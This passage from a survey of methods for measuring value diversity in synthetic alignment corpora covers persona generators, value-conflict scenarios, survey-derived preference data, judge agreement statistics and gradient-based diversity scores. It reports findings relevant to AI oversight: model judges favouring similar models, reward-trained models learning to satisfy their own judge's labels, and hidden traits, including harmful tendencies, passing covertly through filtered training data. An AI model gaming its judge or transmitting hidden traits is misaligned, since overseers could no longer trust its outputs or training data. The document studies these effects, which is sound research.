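Yao showed people pairs of complete answers and asked them to choose the one with the broader range of viewpoints. They picked the answer with only an occupation in 38 percent of judgments and the one with added demographics in 29 percent, which is consistent with the distances on some models. They also picked the occupation-only answer over the full-biography one, by 44 percent to 27 percent, whereas the distances favour the biography on most models. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the raters often disagreed. The raters compared single answers, while the distances describe whole sets, and Yao doesn't treat the test as a validation of the distance measure.

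One alternative is to record positions on named scales. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) has each simulated person answer a questionnaire on a five-point scale, then averages the answers along two or three axes. Two people with opposite attitudes get opposite scores, even if their wording is similar. A developer could score texts this way, for example from 1 (always spare the person's feelings) to 5 (always tell the truth). The scores miss anything the axes leave out, and in this study a language model proposed the axes.

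Paglieri and colleagues optimise their personas to cover the range of attitudes rather than to match a population. They estimate that, on new questionnaires, 25 personas from their best generator covered 82 percent of the possible range, compared with 73 percent for a sample from a dataset based on US demographics.

### Forcing a choice between values

Texts often praise honesty and kindness together without giving either priority. A scenario in which the two conflict shows which one ranks higher. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to twelve frontier models, using more than 300,000 scenarios that require a choice between values. It measures disagreement by scoring how strongly each answer favours the competing values and comparing the scores across models.

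For example, suppose each answer gets a score from 0 (kindness prevails completely) to 6 (honesty prevails completely). If all twelve models score 3, the standard deviation is 0. If six score 1 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2. The average is 3 in both cases, so reporting only the average would hide the division.

The study found that model families consistently differed in which values they put first, even when the models had similar training objectives. This is more direct evidence of different values than the attribution results. A developer could use the same kind of test before mixing generators to find the questions on which a second generator would add a different judgment.

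Some of that added diversity may be unwelcome, though. The scenarios also tested model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often where they disagreed strongly. The paper attributes inconsistent behaviour partly to contradictory principles and ambiguous wording. Two models might therefore share the same values and differ only in how they interpret an unclear rule. Before treating high-disagreement prompts as a source of diversity, a developer should check whether the rule is clear and whether all the answers are acceptable.

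Forced choices also leave out compromises. If the heirloom question allowed only "tell her" and "don't tell her", Corpus B's fourth answer, which suggests asking whether she wants the truth, would fit neither option. A scenario can allow free answers and still make the conflict clear, but someone then has to label those answers.

### Starting from people's answers to a survey

*PLURAL* works in the opposite direction, turning values that people have reported into training data. It draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. For each of 100 respondents in 20 countries, a language model read the respondent's demographic details and answers to groups of related questions. It then wrote scenarios in which someone asks for advice, each with one answer that fits the respondent's values and one that opposes them. A second prompt expanded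 both answers. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs, with the generator for each task chosen at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2.

Agarwal and colleagues used 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe to test whether generation had erased differences between countries or turned everyone in a country into the same stereotype.

To measure differences between countries, they embedded the answers, subtracted each rejected answer's embedding from that of its preferred one, and averaged the results for each respondent. A simple classifier then predicted the respondent's country with 89.4 percent accuracy from the original survey answers and 78.0 percent from the synthetic pairs, compared with 20 percent for guessing. So the synthetic pairs preserved most of the differences between countries in some form.

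The subtraction removes what the two answers share, such as the topic, but not local references that appear only in the preferred answer. The generated texts contain many local references, including Japanese moral concepts and Indian digital services. The classifier may therefore recognise some countries by vocabulary instead of values, as attribution classifiers can recognise models by style. Labelling the verdicts after removing place names and local terms would be a stricter test.

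To measure differences within a country, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the distance between every two respondents, once from the survey and once from the synthetic pairs. After they put both sets of distances on a common scale, the two distributions differed by an average of 0.051, about 5 percent of the average distance between respondents. The synthetic data therefore has about as much spread as the survey.

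This result doesn't show that the same people remain far apart. If someone swapped the synthetic data among respondents at random, the distribution of distances within the country would be unchanged, even though each person would have someone else's values. Correlating the distances for the same pairs of people before and after generation would detect this. A manual check of 50 examples provides some evidence against such a mismatch, since 98 percent were faithful to the respondent's survey answers.

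Training may lose these differences even if the dataset preserves them. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the five countries and compared the models' scores on nine cultural dimensions with the countries' scores. Models trained on the preference pairs kept only about 18 percent of the variation between countries. Models trained for longer on the preferred answers alone kept 30 percent, so the dataset contained more variation than the models trained on preference pairs had learned.

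### Measuring agreement between judges

When a judge labels preference pairs, the judgment to measure is the answer it picks. Two judges who always pick the same answer add no diversity of judgment to each other. The percentage of matching picks is a poor measure, however, because judges can match by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With *pₒ* as the observed share of matches and *pₑ* as the share expected if the judges' labels were unrelated but each label were as common as before,

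κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*).

Kappa corrects agreement rates for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. This correction can change which of two studies shows more agreement. While preparing *PLURAL*, two researchers sorted 59 groups of survey questions by whether they concerned values, perceptions of the world or personal practices. They agreed on 79.7 percent, with a kappa of 0.65. In *DiverValue-Bench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a panel of three model judges to decide whether answers matched users' stated preferences. A human reviewer agreed with the panel at a higher rate, on 86.5 percent of 200 cases, but kappa was lower, at 0.51. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 42 percent agreement in the first study and 73 percent in the second, where most cases had the same label.

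*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applies the same idea to mistakes. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the paper's measure corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. If two judges are each right 90 percent of the time on questions with two options, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 90 percent, the corrected score is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which means they often make the same mistakes. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice.

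The paper reports that model judges tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. This is a reason to be careful with a pipeline such as Dispatch, in which GPT-5.6 Terra judged its own documents and those of another OpenAI model. But the measure requires questions with correct answers. On a dilemma with no correct answer, a developer can calculate kappa from the judges' picks but can't say which judge was wrong.

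### How many independent judges a panel contains

Shared mistakes also limit what a developer gains by averaging several judges' scores. Suppose each of *n* judges gives a score equal to the true quality of a text plus an error. If all errors have the same variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*, the variance of the average error is

(σ²/*n*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With *m* independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

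*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

For five judges with *r* = 0.6, this is 5/3.4 ≈ 1.5. The table shows that larger panels help little when errors are strongly correlated.

| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 1.7 |

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are better than any number whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, so adding a different judge can be more useful than adding another similar one. To estimate this correlation, *r*, a developer needs a set of texts with trusted scores, because the correlation between the judges' raw scores also includes the quality differences that they all detect correctly.

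This effective number measures how reliable the panel's average is, not how many different values the judges hold. Five judges who share the same opinion but make unrelated random errors count as five. The formula also assumes that each text has a true score. If one judge gives more weight to honesty and another to kindness, their difference isn't an error, and averaging their scores produces a compromise that neither holds. When a developer wants the corpus to reflect both views, keeping each judge's labels separate makes more sense.

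### Biased labellers and disputed lists of values

Labelling errors can make a uniform corpus look diverse while barely lowering the measured diversity of a varied one. Suppose every answer in a corpus recommends confession, but the labeller marks 10 percent of them as recommending silence. The effective number rises from 1 to 1.38. Now suppose half the answers recommend confession and half recommend silence, and the labeller mistakes 20 percent of the second half for confession. The shares become 60 and 40 percent, and the effective number falls only from 2 to 1.96.

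The labeller's own values may also bias its labels, and a second model with similar training may make the same errors. A developer can test for this using texts with known verdicts, by requesting equal numbers of answers for each verdict and counting how often the labeller misreads each kind.

In *DiverValue-Bench*, all three judges were also among the five models tested. This conflict of interest makes the human reviewer's check more important. It doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, and the top-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wasn't a judge.

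Researchers also disagree about what belongs on a list of values. Liang and colleagues use seven dimensions: creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalisation and helpfulness. People can reasonably want fluent answers, but fluency is not a reason to tell the sister the truth. A corpus could score as varied on this list because some answers are plain and others imaginative, even if every answer gives the same moral advice.

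*PLURAL* uses a narrower rule that keeps survey questions about how people should behave or what goals are worth pursuing, and excludes questions about whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. The two coders still disagreed on about one question group in five, so even a clear definition leaves borderline cases.

The effective number of values also depends on how finely the list divides them. If every reason in a corpus falls under "honesty", the effective number is 1. If "honesty" is replaced by "telling the truth" and "owning up to mistakes", and the reasons divide evenly between them, the number rises to 2 even though the texts are the same. Comparisons between two corpora are more convincing if they hold with both broad and narrow categories.

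### When disagreement is only noise

A judge may pick a different answer when it sees the same pair again. Repeating the labels shows how much of the disagreement between judges comes from this. Suppose each of two judges contradicts its own earlier pick on 15 percent of pairs, and the two judges disagree with each other on 20 percent. If both had the same underlying preferences, and their random changes were equally common and independent, they would still disagree on 15 percent. With *d* as the share of pairs on which their underlying preferences differ,

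0.20 = 0.15(1 − *d*) + 0.85*d*,

which gives *d* = 0.07. The judges really differ on about 7 percent of pairs, roughly a third of the disagreement that a single round of labels would show.

If a generator gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, that variation is real within-source diversity, even if the generator has no settled view. For example, if a model recommends confession in six answers out of ten and silence in the other four, the corpus contains both recommendations, and the trained model will learn from both.

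Sources can also disagree consistently for reasons other than values. Their answers may reflect different assumptions about whether the heirloom can be repaired or whether the movers will lose their jobs. Adding the missing facts to the prompt and collecting new answers would test this. If the sources then agree, they differed about the situation, and if they still disagree, a difference in values becomes more likely.

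## Whether surface measures track diversity of values

*Surface measures* of diversity are computed from wording, style or whole-text embeddings, without labelling the judgments or values in each text. They take less time and money than labelling, so a developer could skip the labels if surface measures rose and fell with the diversity of those judgments and values.

### The heirloom corpora side by side

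| Score | Corpus A | Corpus B | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | A |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.56 | A |
| Effective number of words | 26 | 10.8 | A |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0 | 0.71 | A |
| Mean pairwise distance (assumed similarities) | 0.50 | 0.20 | A |
| Vendi Score (assumed similarities) | 2.93 | 1.80 | A |
| Effective number of judgments | 1 | 4 | B |

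All six surface measures in the table rank A first, but the judgment labels rank B first. Two other surface measures, graph entropy and the type-token ratio with a seven-word window, give a tie.

This example proves that a reversal is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Both corpora were constructed to produce the reversal, and the embedding similarities are assumed. How often it happens in real corpora depends on whether their wording and verdicts vary together.

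Suppose the distance between two texts is 0.20 if their styles differ, plus 0.05 if their verdicts differ. If there are four equally common styles and four equally common verdicts, a random pair differs in style three quarters of the time and in verdict just as often.

| Corpus | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| One style, one verdict | 0 |
| One style, four verdicts | 0.04 |
| Four styles, one verdict | 0.15 |
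| Four styles, four verdicts | 0.19 |

The score ranks the first and last corpora correctly but the middle two in the wrong order, so testing it only on the first and last would suggest that it tracks verdicts perfectly. A surface measure can therefore do well in a test where style and verdict vary together and fail on a corpus where they don't. Alignment pipelines often produce the third kind of corpus on purpose, since they vary document types and scenarios while keeping the target content the same.

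The evidence from EmbDivBench and attribution accuracy in earlier sections doesn't settle whether surface measures track diversity of values. EmbDivBench sorts texts by topic, so opposite opinions on one topic fall in the same category. High attribution accuracy may come from formatting alone. A useful test has to vary the content of texts separately from their style.

### Holding form constant

Tevet and Berant started this line of testing in 2021. They distinguished diversity of *form* (how a text says something) from diversity of *content* (what it says). They controlled one aspect of diversity and checked whether a measure responded. In one version, they changed a model's sampling temperature. In another, they asked crowdworkers to write sets of answers to a prompt, either with different content or with the same content in different words. They also had people rate the diversity of the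 sets, as a comparison for the automatic measures.

Changing the temperature mostly affected form, with little effect on meaning. On the human-written sets, human raters were much better than any automatic measure at recognising diverse content. The best automatic measure was cosine distance between Sentence-BERT sentence embeddings.

Tevet and Berant then took a subset in which the sets with varied content and the sets with uniform content had similar diversity of form. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every measure based on a neural network did worse on this subset. Part of the measures' apparent sensitivity to content was therefore sensitivity to form. People who write answers with different content also tend to use different words, so an embedding measure can score well by detecting the difference in words without detecting the difference in content.

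The test used short texts and embedding models that are now old, and "content" is broader than values. For example, two endings to a story can differ in what happens but not in what they treat as right. Schaeffer and colleagues say that nobody has repeated the test with current embedding models, prompts from real users and many answers per prompt. They propose collecting human similarity judgments on matched sets of answers and testing every candidate measure against those judgments.

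### More random sampling, similar values

The clearest evidence about values comes from a comparison of people and models on the same everyday prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the study behind Community Alignment, a public dataset of preferences. The study surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

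The team put together 60 prompts of the kind people give chatbots, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Most of the answer sets concerned two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and, for each one, chose among a balanced answer, one answer from each end of a dimension, and a standard answer from a Llama model. The team scored the traditional or survival answer 0, the balanced one 0.5 and the secular or self-expression one 1, then averaged each person's scores.

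The team then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. GPT-4o was right 80 to 91 percent of the time on model-written answers the team had curated by hand and labelled. In all five countries, people's scores spread widely around the balanced point. In English, the scores of all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the chart and matched only 41 percent of people's scores.

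Zhang and colleagues got the 41 percent by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people at or above both. This can overstate how many people the models match, because it counts a person with extreme secular views as matched even if no model scores nearly that high. The human spread, however, is partly noise. If the prompts divide evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension averages about seven choices, or fewer if they sometimes preferred the Llama answer. Picking at random among the three scored answers would give averages with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models answered every prompt, so their averages are less noisy. Noise of this size can't explain why all the models fell on the same side of the balanced answers.

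Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no steady relationship between temperature and how much of the two dimensions the answers covered. Yao similarly found that a higher temperature barely changed the distance between extracted opinions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, however, n-gram and embedding scores rose almost perfectly with temperature. A developer who raised the temperature and saw those scores improve could easily mistake the improvement for a wider range of views in the corpus. This comparison is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues computed no wording or embedding scores for their answers, and the other studies used different models and prompts.

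Sampling the same model several times also often missed some values. Averaged over models, a set of four answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time and at least one survival answer 30 percent of the time. When the team instead asked for all four answers in one request and told the model to make them "represent diverse values", these rates rose to 60 and 53 percent, although the instruction named none of the four values. So the models could write traditional and survival answers but rarely did so by default.

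If 21 models all lean the same way, adding more of them to a mix of generators can bring in new phrasing without bringing in values from the missing half of either dimension. Varying the language of the prompts may widen the range of values more, since the lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

### Rewording a prompt for more original metaphors

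Schaeffer and colleagues compared embeddings and ideas more directly by measuring both in the same experiment. They tested the request "Write a metaphor about" a topic alongside five variants. One variant asked for a "creative" metaphor, and another told the model to work out what most models would say and do something else. The most effective variant began by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. They used the same 12 topics and 15 models as in their other tests and collected 750 answers for each combination of topic and variant.

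One of their measures was *effective rank*, which applies the Vendi Score's formula after subtracting the average vector, so it works like a count of the directions in which the answers vary. Another, the *participation ratio*, also counts directions but gives more weight to those with the most variation. To measure the diversity of ideas, the team had a language model assign each answer to one core idea, then computed the effective number of ideas.

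| | Original prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, each model's answers alone | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Participation ratio, pooled | 13.8 | 44.8 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The pooled effective rank rose by 175 percent and the effective number of ideas by 19 percent. Answer length doesn't explain the gain in effective rank, since the variant with the biggest gain also had the shortest answers. The increase in the effective number of ideas was not statistically significant. The smallest p-value for any variant was 0.39, which in a sign test on 12 topics corresponds to a rise in eight topics and a fall in four.

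This does not prove that the number of ideas stayed the same. A sign test on 12 topics needs at least ten of them to move in the same direction to reach significance, so it can easily miss a moderate change. The labeller also could not assign 39 to 45 percent of answers to an idea under the strongest variants, compared with 20 percent of the original answers. Some of these unassigned answers may contain new ideas that the count left out, and others may be striking images with no clear idea.

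One measure of ideas did improve, as the most common idea's share of the answers that the labeller could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The variants therefore seem to have made that idea less common without clearly adding others. Judged by effective rank alone, the change would have looked much larger. Effective rank also started at 43.7, when there were only about three effective ideas, so most of the directions it counts must reflect something other than the core idea, such as imagery, vocabulary or sentence form.

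### Strategies in mathematics

Mathematics allows a clearer test, because people agree fairly well on whether two correct solutions use the same method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted two solutions as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Annotators with engineering degrees labelled 80 pairs of solutions, with two annotators per pair, and agreed on 80 percent of the pairs.

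The team compared these labels with a word-pair distance and an embedding distance. Both measures rated some pairs with the same approach as far apart and some pairs with different approaches as close. Lee and colleagues identify two causes. The first is overlap, because most correct solutions to a problem restate the same conditions and end in the same format. At the median problem, 61 percent of the words overlapped, and the measures separated approaches much less well when the overlap was high. The second is rewording. When the team made small local changes, such as writing *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, pairs with the same approach moved farther apart than pairs with different approaches.

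For a larger test, GPT-5.2 sorted solutions by approach. It matched the human reference labels on 85 percent of the 80 pairs. It was reliable on clear cases, missing only 2 of the 64 pairs on which both annotators had agreed, but did poorly on borderline ones, matching the reference on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs.

The team tested whether five measures could identify the more diverse of two sets of four solutions. The measures did well when one set used a single approach and the other used two. Their accuracy dropped substantially when the sets used two and three approaches, or three and four. The same pattern held with other embedding models and with measures designed for mathematics. For an alignment corpus, the equivalent would be a measure that detects when every answer gives the same advice but can't distinguish a corpus with two positions from one with three.

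In several cases, rewarding a model for surface diversity led it to use fewer approaches in its correct solutions. Lee and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning, rewarding either correct answers alone or correct answers plus some kind of surface diversity. They then estimated how many approaches 16 correct solutions would contain.

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
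| None (before training) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correct answers | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Correct answers and embedding diversity | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Correct answers and text diversity | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Correct answers and different equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than it had before training. On the larger model, all three diversity rewards did worse than rewarding correctness alone. Models rewarded for varied text or equations kept their scores on those measures while their range of approaches narrowed. About 81 percent of the later gain in text diversity came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach but wrote it up differently.

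Using a language model's approach labels as the reward didn't solve the problem. When an independent judge did the labelling, the number of approaches fell to between 1.43 and 1.50, compared with 1.79 when only correctness was rewarded. The judge that supplied the reward gave higher counts, which suggests that the model had learned to produce answers that this judge would label as different. A developer who selects or generates texts by a label score should therefore check the result with a labeller that wasn't used in the selection.

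These problems have correct answers and a fixed notation, so the results may not carry over exactly to values. Surface measures could well detect differences in values less reliably than differences in method, because a new verdict can depend on the single word "never", while a new method usually changes many lines of a solution.

### Opinions on subjective questions

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, trained models to consider a question from several people's points of view. To measure the diversity of each output, they first split it into one passage per point of view, embedded the passages and averaged the similarities over all pairs. They abandoned this score because it was too sensitive to wording to capture differences in opinion.

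They give no figures for that failure, so it is an informed complaint rather than a test result. Their published formula also averages cosine similarities without converting them to distances, so a higher value would mean more similar opinions. If their program did the same, that error could have contributed to the failure.

The replacement measure is less directly related to opinions than the one it replaced. It averages eight scores for features such as vocabulary, sentence length and function words. Because the questions were multiple-choice, Wang and colleagues could also count how many different options a model's output supported. This count can be compared with the averaged score.

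| Training | Global opinion | Ethics | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on several roles | 1.91 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Same, then rewarded for correct answers | 1.73 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| Same, then also rewarded for varied wording | 2.07 | 1.41 | 1.44 |

Between the first row and the second, the number of opinions fell on all three sets of questions, while the wording score rose on all three for each of the four models in the study. With the reward for varied wording, both measures rose. The wording score, a surface measure, therefore rose in one step as the number of opinions fell and in another as it rose. The falls are small and reported without error margins. Shorter outputs may partly explain them, since the average output shrank from about 1,570 words to 850 between the first two stages, and a shorter text has less room for a second opinion.

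### Labels also depend on the format

Value labels have their own weakness, which limits how well they can be used to check a surface measure. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred the values of five small open models in two ways. In the short format, a model chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking the food, and each action had a list of values attached. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance, and GPT-4o identified the values in each.

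The two rankings of values correlated only weakly. Rankings based on 5 arguments also differed from those based on 10 or 20. Alignment training improved consistency only modestly. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the method, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. Either way, if one generator wrote short verdicts and another wrote long discussions, their value labels could differ because of the format. A fair check of a surface measure needs labels from texts of the same type and similar length.

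### Traits with no visible sign in the text

Neither surface measures nor labels would help in a case described in *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper. Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed through filtered numbers in the same way.

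The trait generally transferred only when the model that wrote the data and the model that learned from it had the same base model or nearly identical ones. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. If both models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the writing model's outputs moves the learning model towards the writing model, whatever the outputs are about.

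No one labelling those lists would record an opinion about owls, and a language model asked to find the trait in them couldn't do so reliably. The diversity of a corpus's visible values therefore doesn't fully describe what its sources might pass on. In a mixture of generators, the condition means that one built from the trained model's own base could pass on a hidden trait, while generators from other companies probably could not. A developer can tell which generators share that base only from records of where the models came from, not from any score computed from the texts.

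### What surface measures are good for

Surface measures are still useful. They take little computation, whereas labelling 10,000 texts takes thousands of calls to a language model or weeks of human work. A developer can run them on every version of a corpus and label only a sample. They also reveal obvious failures such as stock openings, near-duplicates and a generator that has started to repeat itself, and the mathematics results suggest that they can often distinguish a set with one approach from a set with several.

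Embedding distances may also work better on extracted opinions than on whole texts. Extraction removes greetings, restated facts and closing lines, the kind of shared material that hid differences between solutions in Lee and colleagues' tests. It also makes the opinions similar in length. Yao measured distances between extracted opinions, but nobody has shown that these distances follow people's judgments of disagreement. Extraction may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues' embedding score failed even though they had separated the opinions first. However, their passages were stretches of reasoning, not single claims. An embedding model can also place two extracted opinions close together when they differ only by a "never".

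Surface measures are more reliable when the texts being compared have already been labeled as taking the same position. Nair and Wang grouped arguments by the value they expressed, then used the compression ratio to measure how varied the arguments for each value were. A developer could do the same with judgments, reporting the effective number of judgments and then the surface diversity among texts that share a judgment. If every text should refuse to help with fraud, the effective number should be 1 and the surface diversity should be high.

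### Which inferences survive

One inference from surface diversity to diversity of judgments is strictly valid. If a labeller always gives the same text the same label, the judgments in a set of answers to one prompt can't have higher entropy than the texts, so the effective number of judgments is at most the effective number of distinct texts. Suppose 990 of 1,000 answers are identical and the other ten are all different. The entropy of the texts is 0.079, so the effective number of judgments can't exceed exp(0.079) = 1.08. This limit applies to exact copies, not to texts that are merely close together in embedding space, which is how Corpus B can have a Vendi Score of 1.80 and four judgments.

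No surface score, however high, guarantees diversity of values, because every text in the corpus may still reach the same verdict, as in Corpus A.

A change in a surface diversity score is a reason to look at the texts. If the score falls sharply between two versions of a corpus with the same prompts and sample sizes, it is more plausible that the newer version expresses fewer distinct value judgments, though a stricter house style could cause the same fall. A rise is weaker evidence of new judgments, especially if the developer has just changed something that mainly affects form, such as the temperature, the document types or the generator.

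A developer can test whether a diversity score tracks verdicts by repeating Tevet and Berant's test on a small scale. They would take a few dozen prompts from the corpus and prepare some sets of answers that share a verdict and some that don't, with equally varied wording in both. If the score doesn't distinguish them, it shouldn't count as evidence about the verdicts in the full corpus.

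## Whether diversity scores predict what a trained model does

A corpus's diversity score is useful if it predicts how a model trained on the corpus will behave, even if nobody is sure what the score measures. Psychologists call this property *predictive validity*. An entrance exam has it if the marks predict later grades.

To test whether a diversity score predicts what a trained model does, researchers need many corpora. They score each corpus, train a copy of the same base model on it, and check whether the scores rank the trained models in the same order as measurements of their behavior. Each corpus counts as one observation, however many texts it contains. With ten corpora, a rank correlation of 0.6 is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

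### Why a good forecast doesn't prove that a score measures diversity

Suppose a strong generator writes three corpora and a weak one writes three more, all of the same size.

| Generator | Diversity scores | Accuracy of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 38, 40, 42 | 70%, 71%, 70% |
| Weak | 28, 30, 32 | 50%, 51%, 50% |

Higher diversity scores go with higher accuracy across all six corpora, but not within the set of three from each generator. The score predicts accuracy only because it indicates which generator wrote the corpus, so editing a corpus to raise its score would not make the trained model more accurate. Differences in size, text length, difficulty or similarity to the test can produce a similar correlation. A convincing study holds these constant, or deliberately varies diversity and tests whether the model's behaviour changes.

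### The Vendi Score on training gradients

*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for a score that predicts how well a model handles unfamiliar tests. Its measure, *G-Vendi*, uses the Vendi Score formula but replaces text embeddings with gradients. A model's *loss* on a text measures how badly it predicts the text. The *gradient* lists how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, so it shows which way training on the text would push the model.

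If a model takes a small training step on text *z*, its loss on another text *z′* falls roughly in proportion to the product of the two gradients:

reduction in loss on *z′* ∝ ∇loss(*z*) · ∇loss(*z′*).

Two texts with nearly the same gradient teach nearly the same thing, whatever their wording. Jung and colleagues reasoned that if the test is unknown, texts that push in many directions are more likely to help with it. They compute the score in four steps:

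1. A small proxy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, reads each prompt and answer, and a program computes the gradient for the answer. The proxy needs no training on the corpus.
2. The program scales every gradient to length 1.
3. It multiplies each gradient by a random table of +1s and −1s, which shrinks it from about half a billion numbers to 1,024 and roughly preserves the similarities.
4. It computes the Vendi Score from the similarities between the shrunken gradients.

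(The paper calls the result unbounded, but with 1,024 numbers per text it can't exceed 1,024.)

A diversity score computed from gradients can miss differences in verdict. The gradient for an answer is the sum of the gradients for its words, so if an answer has one decisive word and many routine ones, most of its gradient comes from the routine words. Suppose four answers recommend four different actions, and each gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and a verdict-specific part of length 1, with the shared part and the four verdict-specific parts all at right angles to one another. Any two gradients then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, and the diversity score is 1.42, although there are four verdicts.

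### Results on mathematics and inference

Jung and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions, and the same number of examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. They drew 300 subsets of fixed sizes from these pools and trained a model on each. For each task, they tested the models on seven benchmarks unlike the training data. The table gives the rank correlation between each diversity score and average performance.

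| Score | Mathematics | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Entropy of reasoning skills, labelled by models | 0.81 | – |
| Vendi Score, text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean pairwise distance, text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |

G-Vendi predicted model performance best, by a clear margin on mathematics and a small one on inference. The surface measures also predicted it moderately well. However, a score that predicts performance does not necessarily measure diversity. For example, higher *perplexity*, which means that a language model predicts a text less well, went with worse models in mathematics and better ones in inference, so neither correlation can establish that perplexity measures diversity.

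Each task's subsets come from one pool and are compared at equal size, which rules out differences between generators and the effect of size. The subsets may still differ in difficulty, since one with more unusual problems may also have harder ones. The correlation also depends on the proxy model. On mathematics subsets of 10,000 examples, it was 0.91 with a small Llama model but 0.77 with a version of the Qwen proxy that had no instruction training.

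Models trained on 10,000 diverse examples often did better on unfamiliar benchmarks than models trained on 100,000 less diverse ones. On new problems of the same kind as the training data, the size of the training set mattered more, and increasing diversity beyond a fairly low level didn't reliably help.

In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues separated varied reasoning from varied surroundings by creating one dataset from many example problems and few personas, and another from few example problems and many personas. They then compared samples of 10,000 texts.

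| | DiverseReason | DiversePersona |
|---|---|---|
| Example problems | 10,000 | 100 |
| Personas | 100 | 10,000 |
| Performance on unfamiliar benchmarks | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Vendi Score, text embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |

A developer who chose by text embeddings would have picked the worse dataset. (With 50,000 texts the two embedding scores were nearly tied, and G-Vendi still preferred DiverseReason.)

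The team also used gradients to build datasets. Their method groups existing problems by gradient, generates new ones and keeps only those that fall in groups with few problems. Performance kept improving beyond 100,000 problems, whereas with ordinary generation and persona prompting it levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000. This is better evidence than a correlation because the team changed the data deliberately. However, the method may discard routine problems more often than hard ones, so the gain may not come from diversity alone.

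### Correct answers are not values

All these outcomes are capabilities. To predict a model's values, a developer first has to specify whether success means that the model behaves the same way in unfamiliar situations or that it expresses a range of views on disputed questions.

A score that correctly predicts a model's capability can be wrong about its conduct, because the two can move in opposite directions. Baines and colleagues invented "Python 4", a fictional version of Python. They trained models on documents about it and then on worked solutions that demonstrated only four of its eight special rules. Afterwards the models solved more coding problems, including ones whose reference solutions used the other four rules, but mostly with workarounds. In separate tests, the models used those four undemonstrated rules less than before.

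### How example answers set a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured stances repeatedly during training. They define a model's value on a topic as its average probabilities of supporting, staying neutral and opposing. To estimate these, they sampled five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

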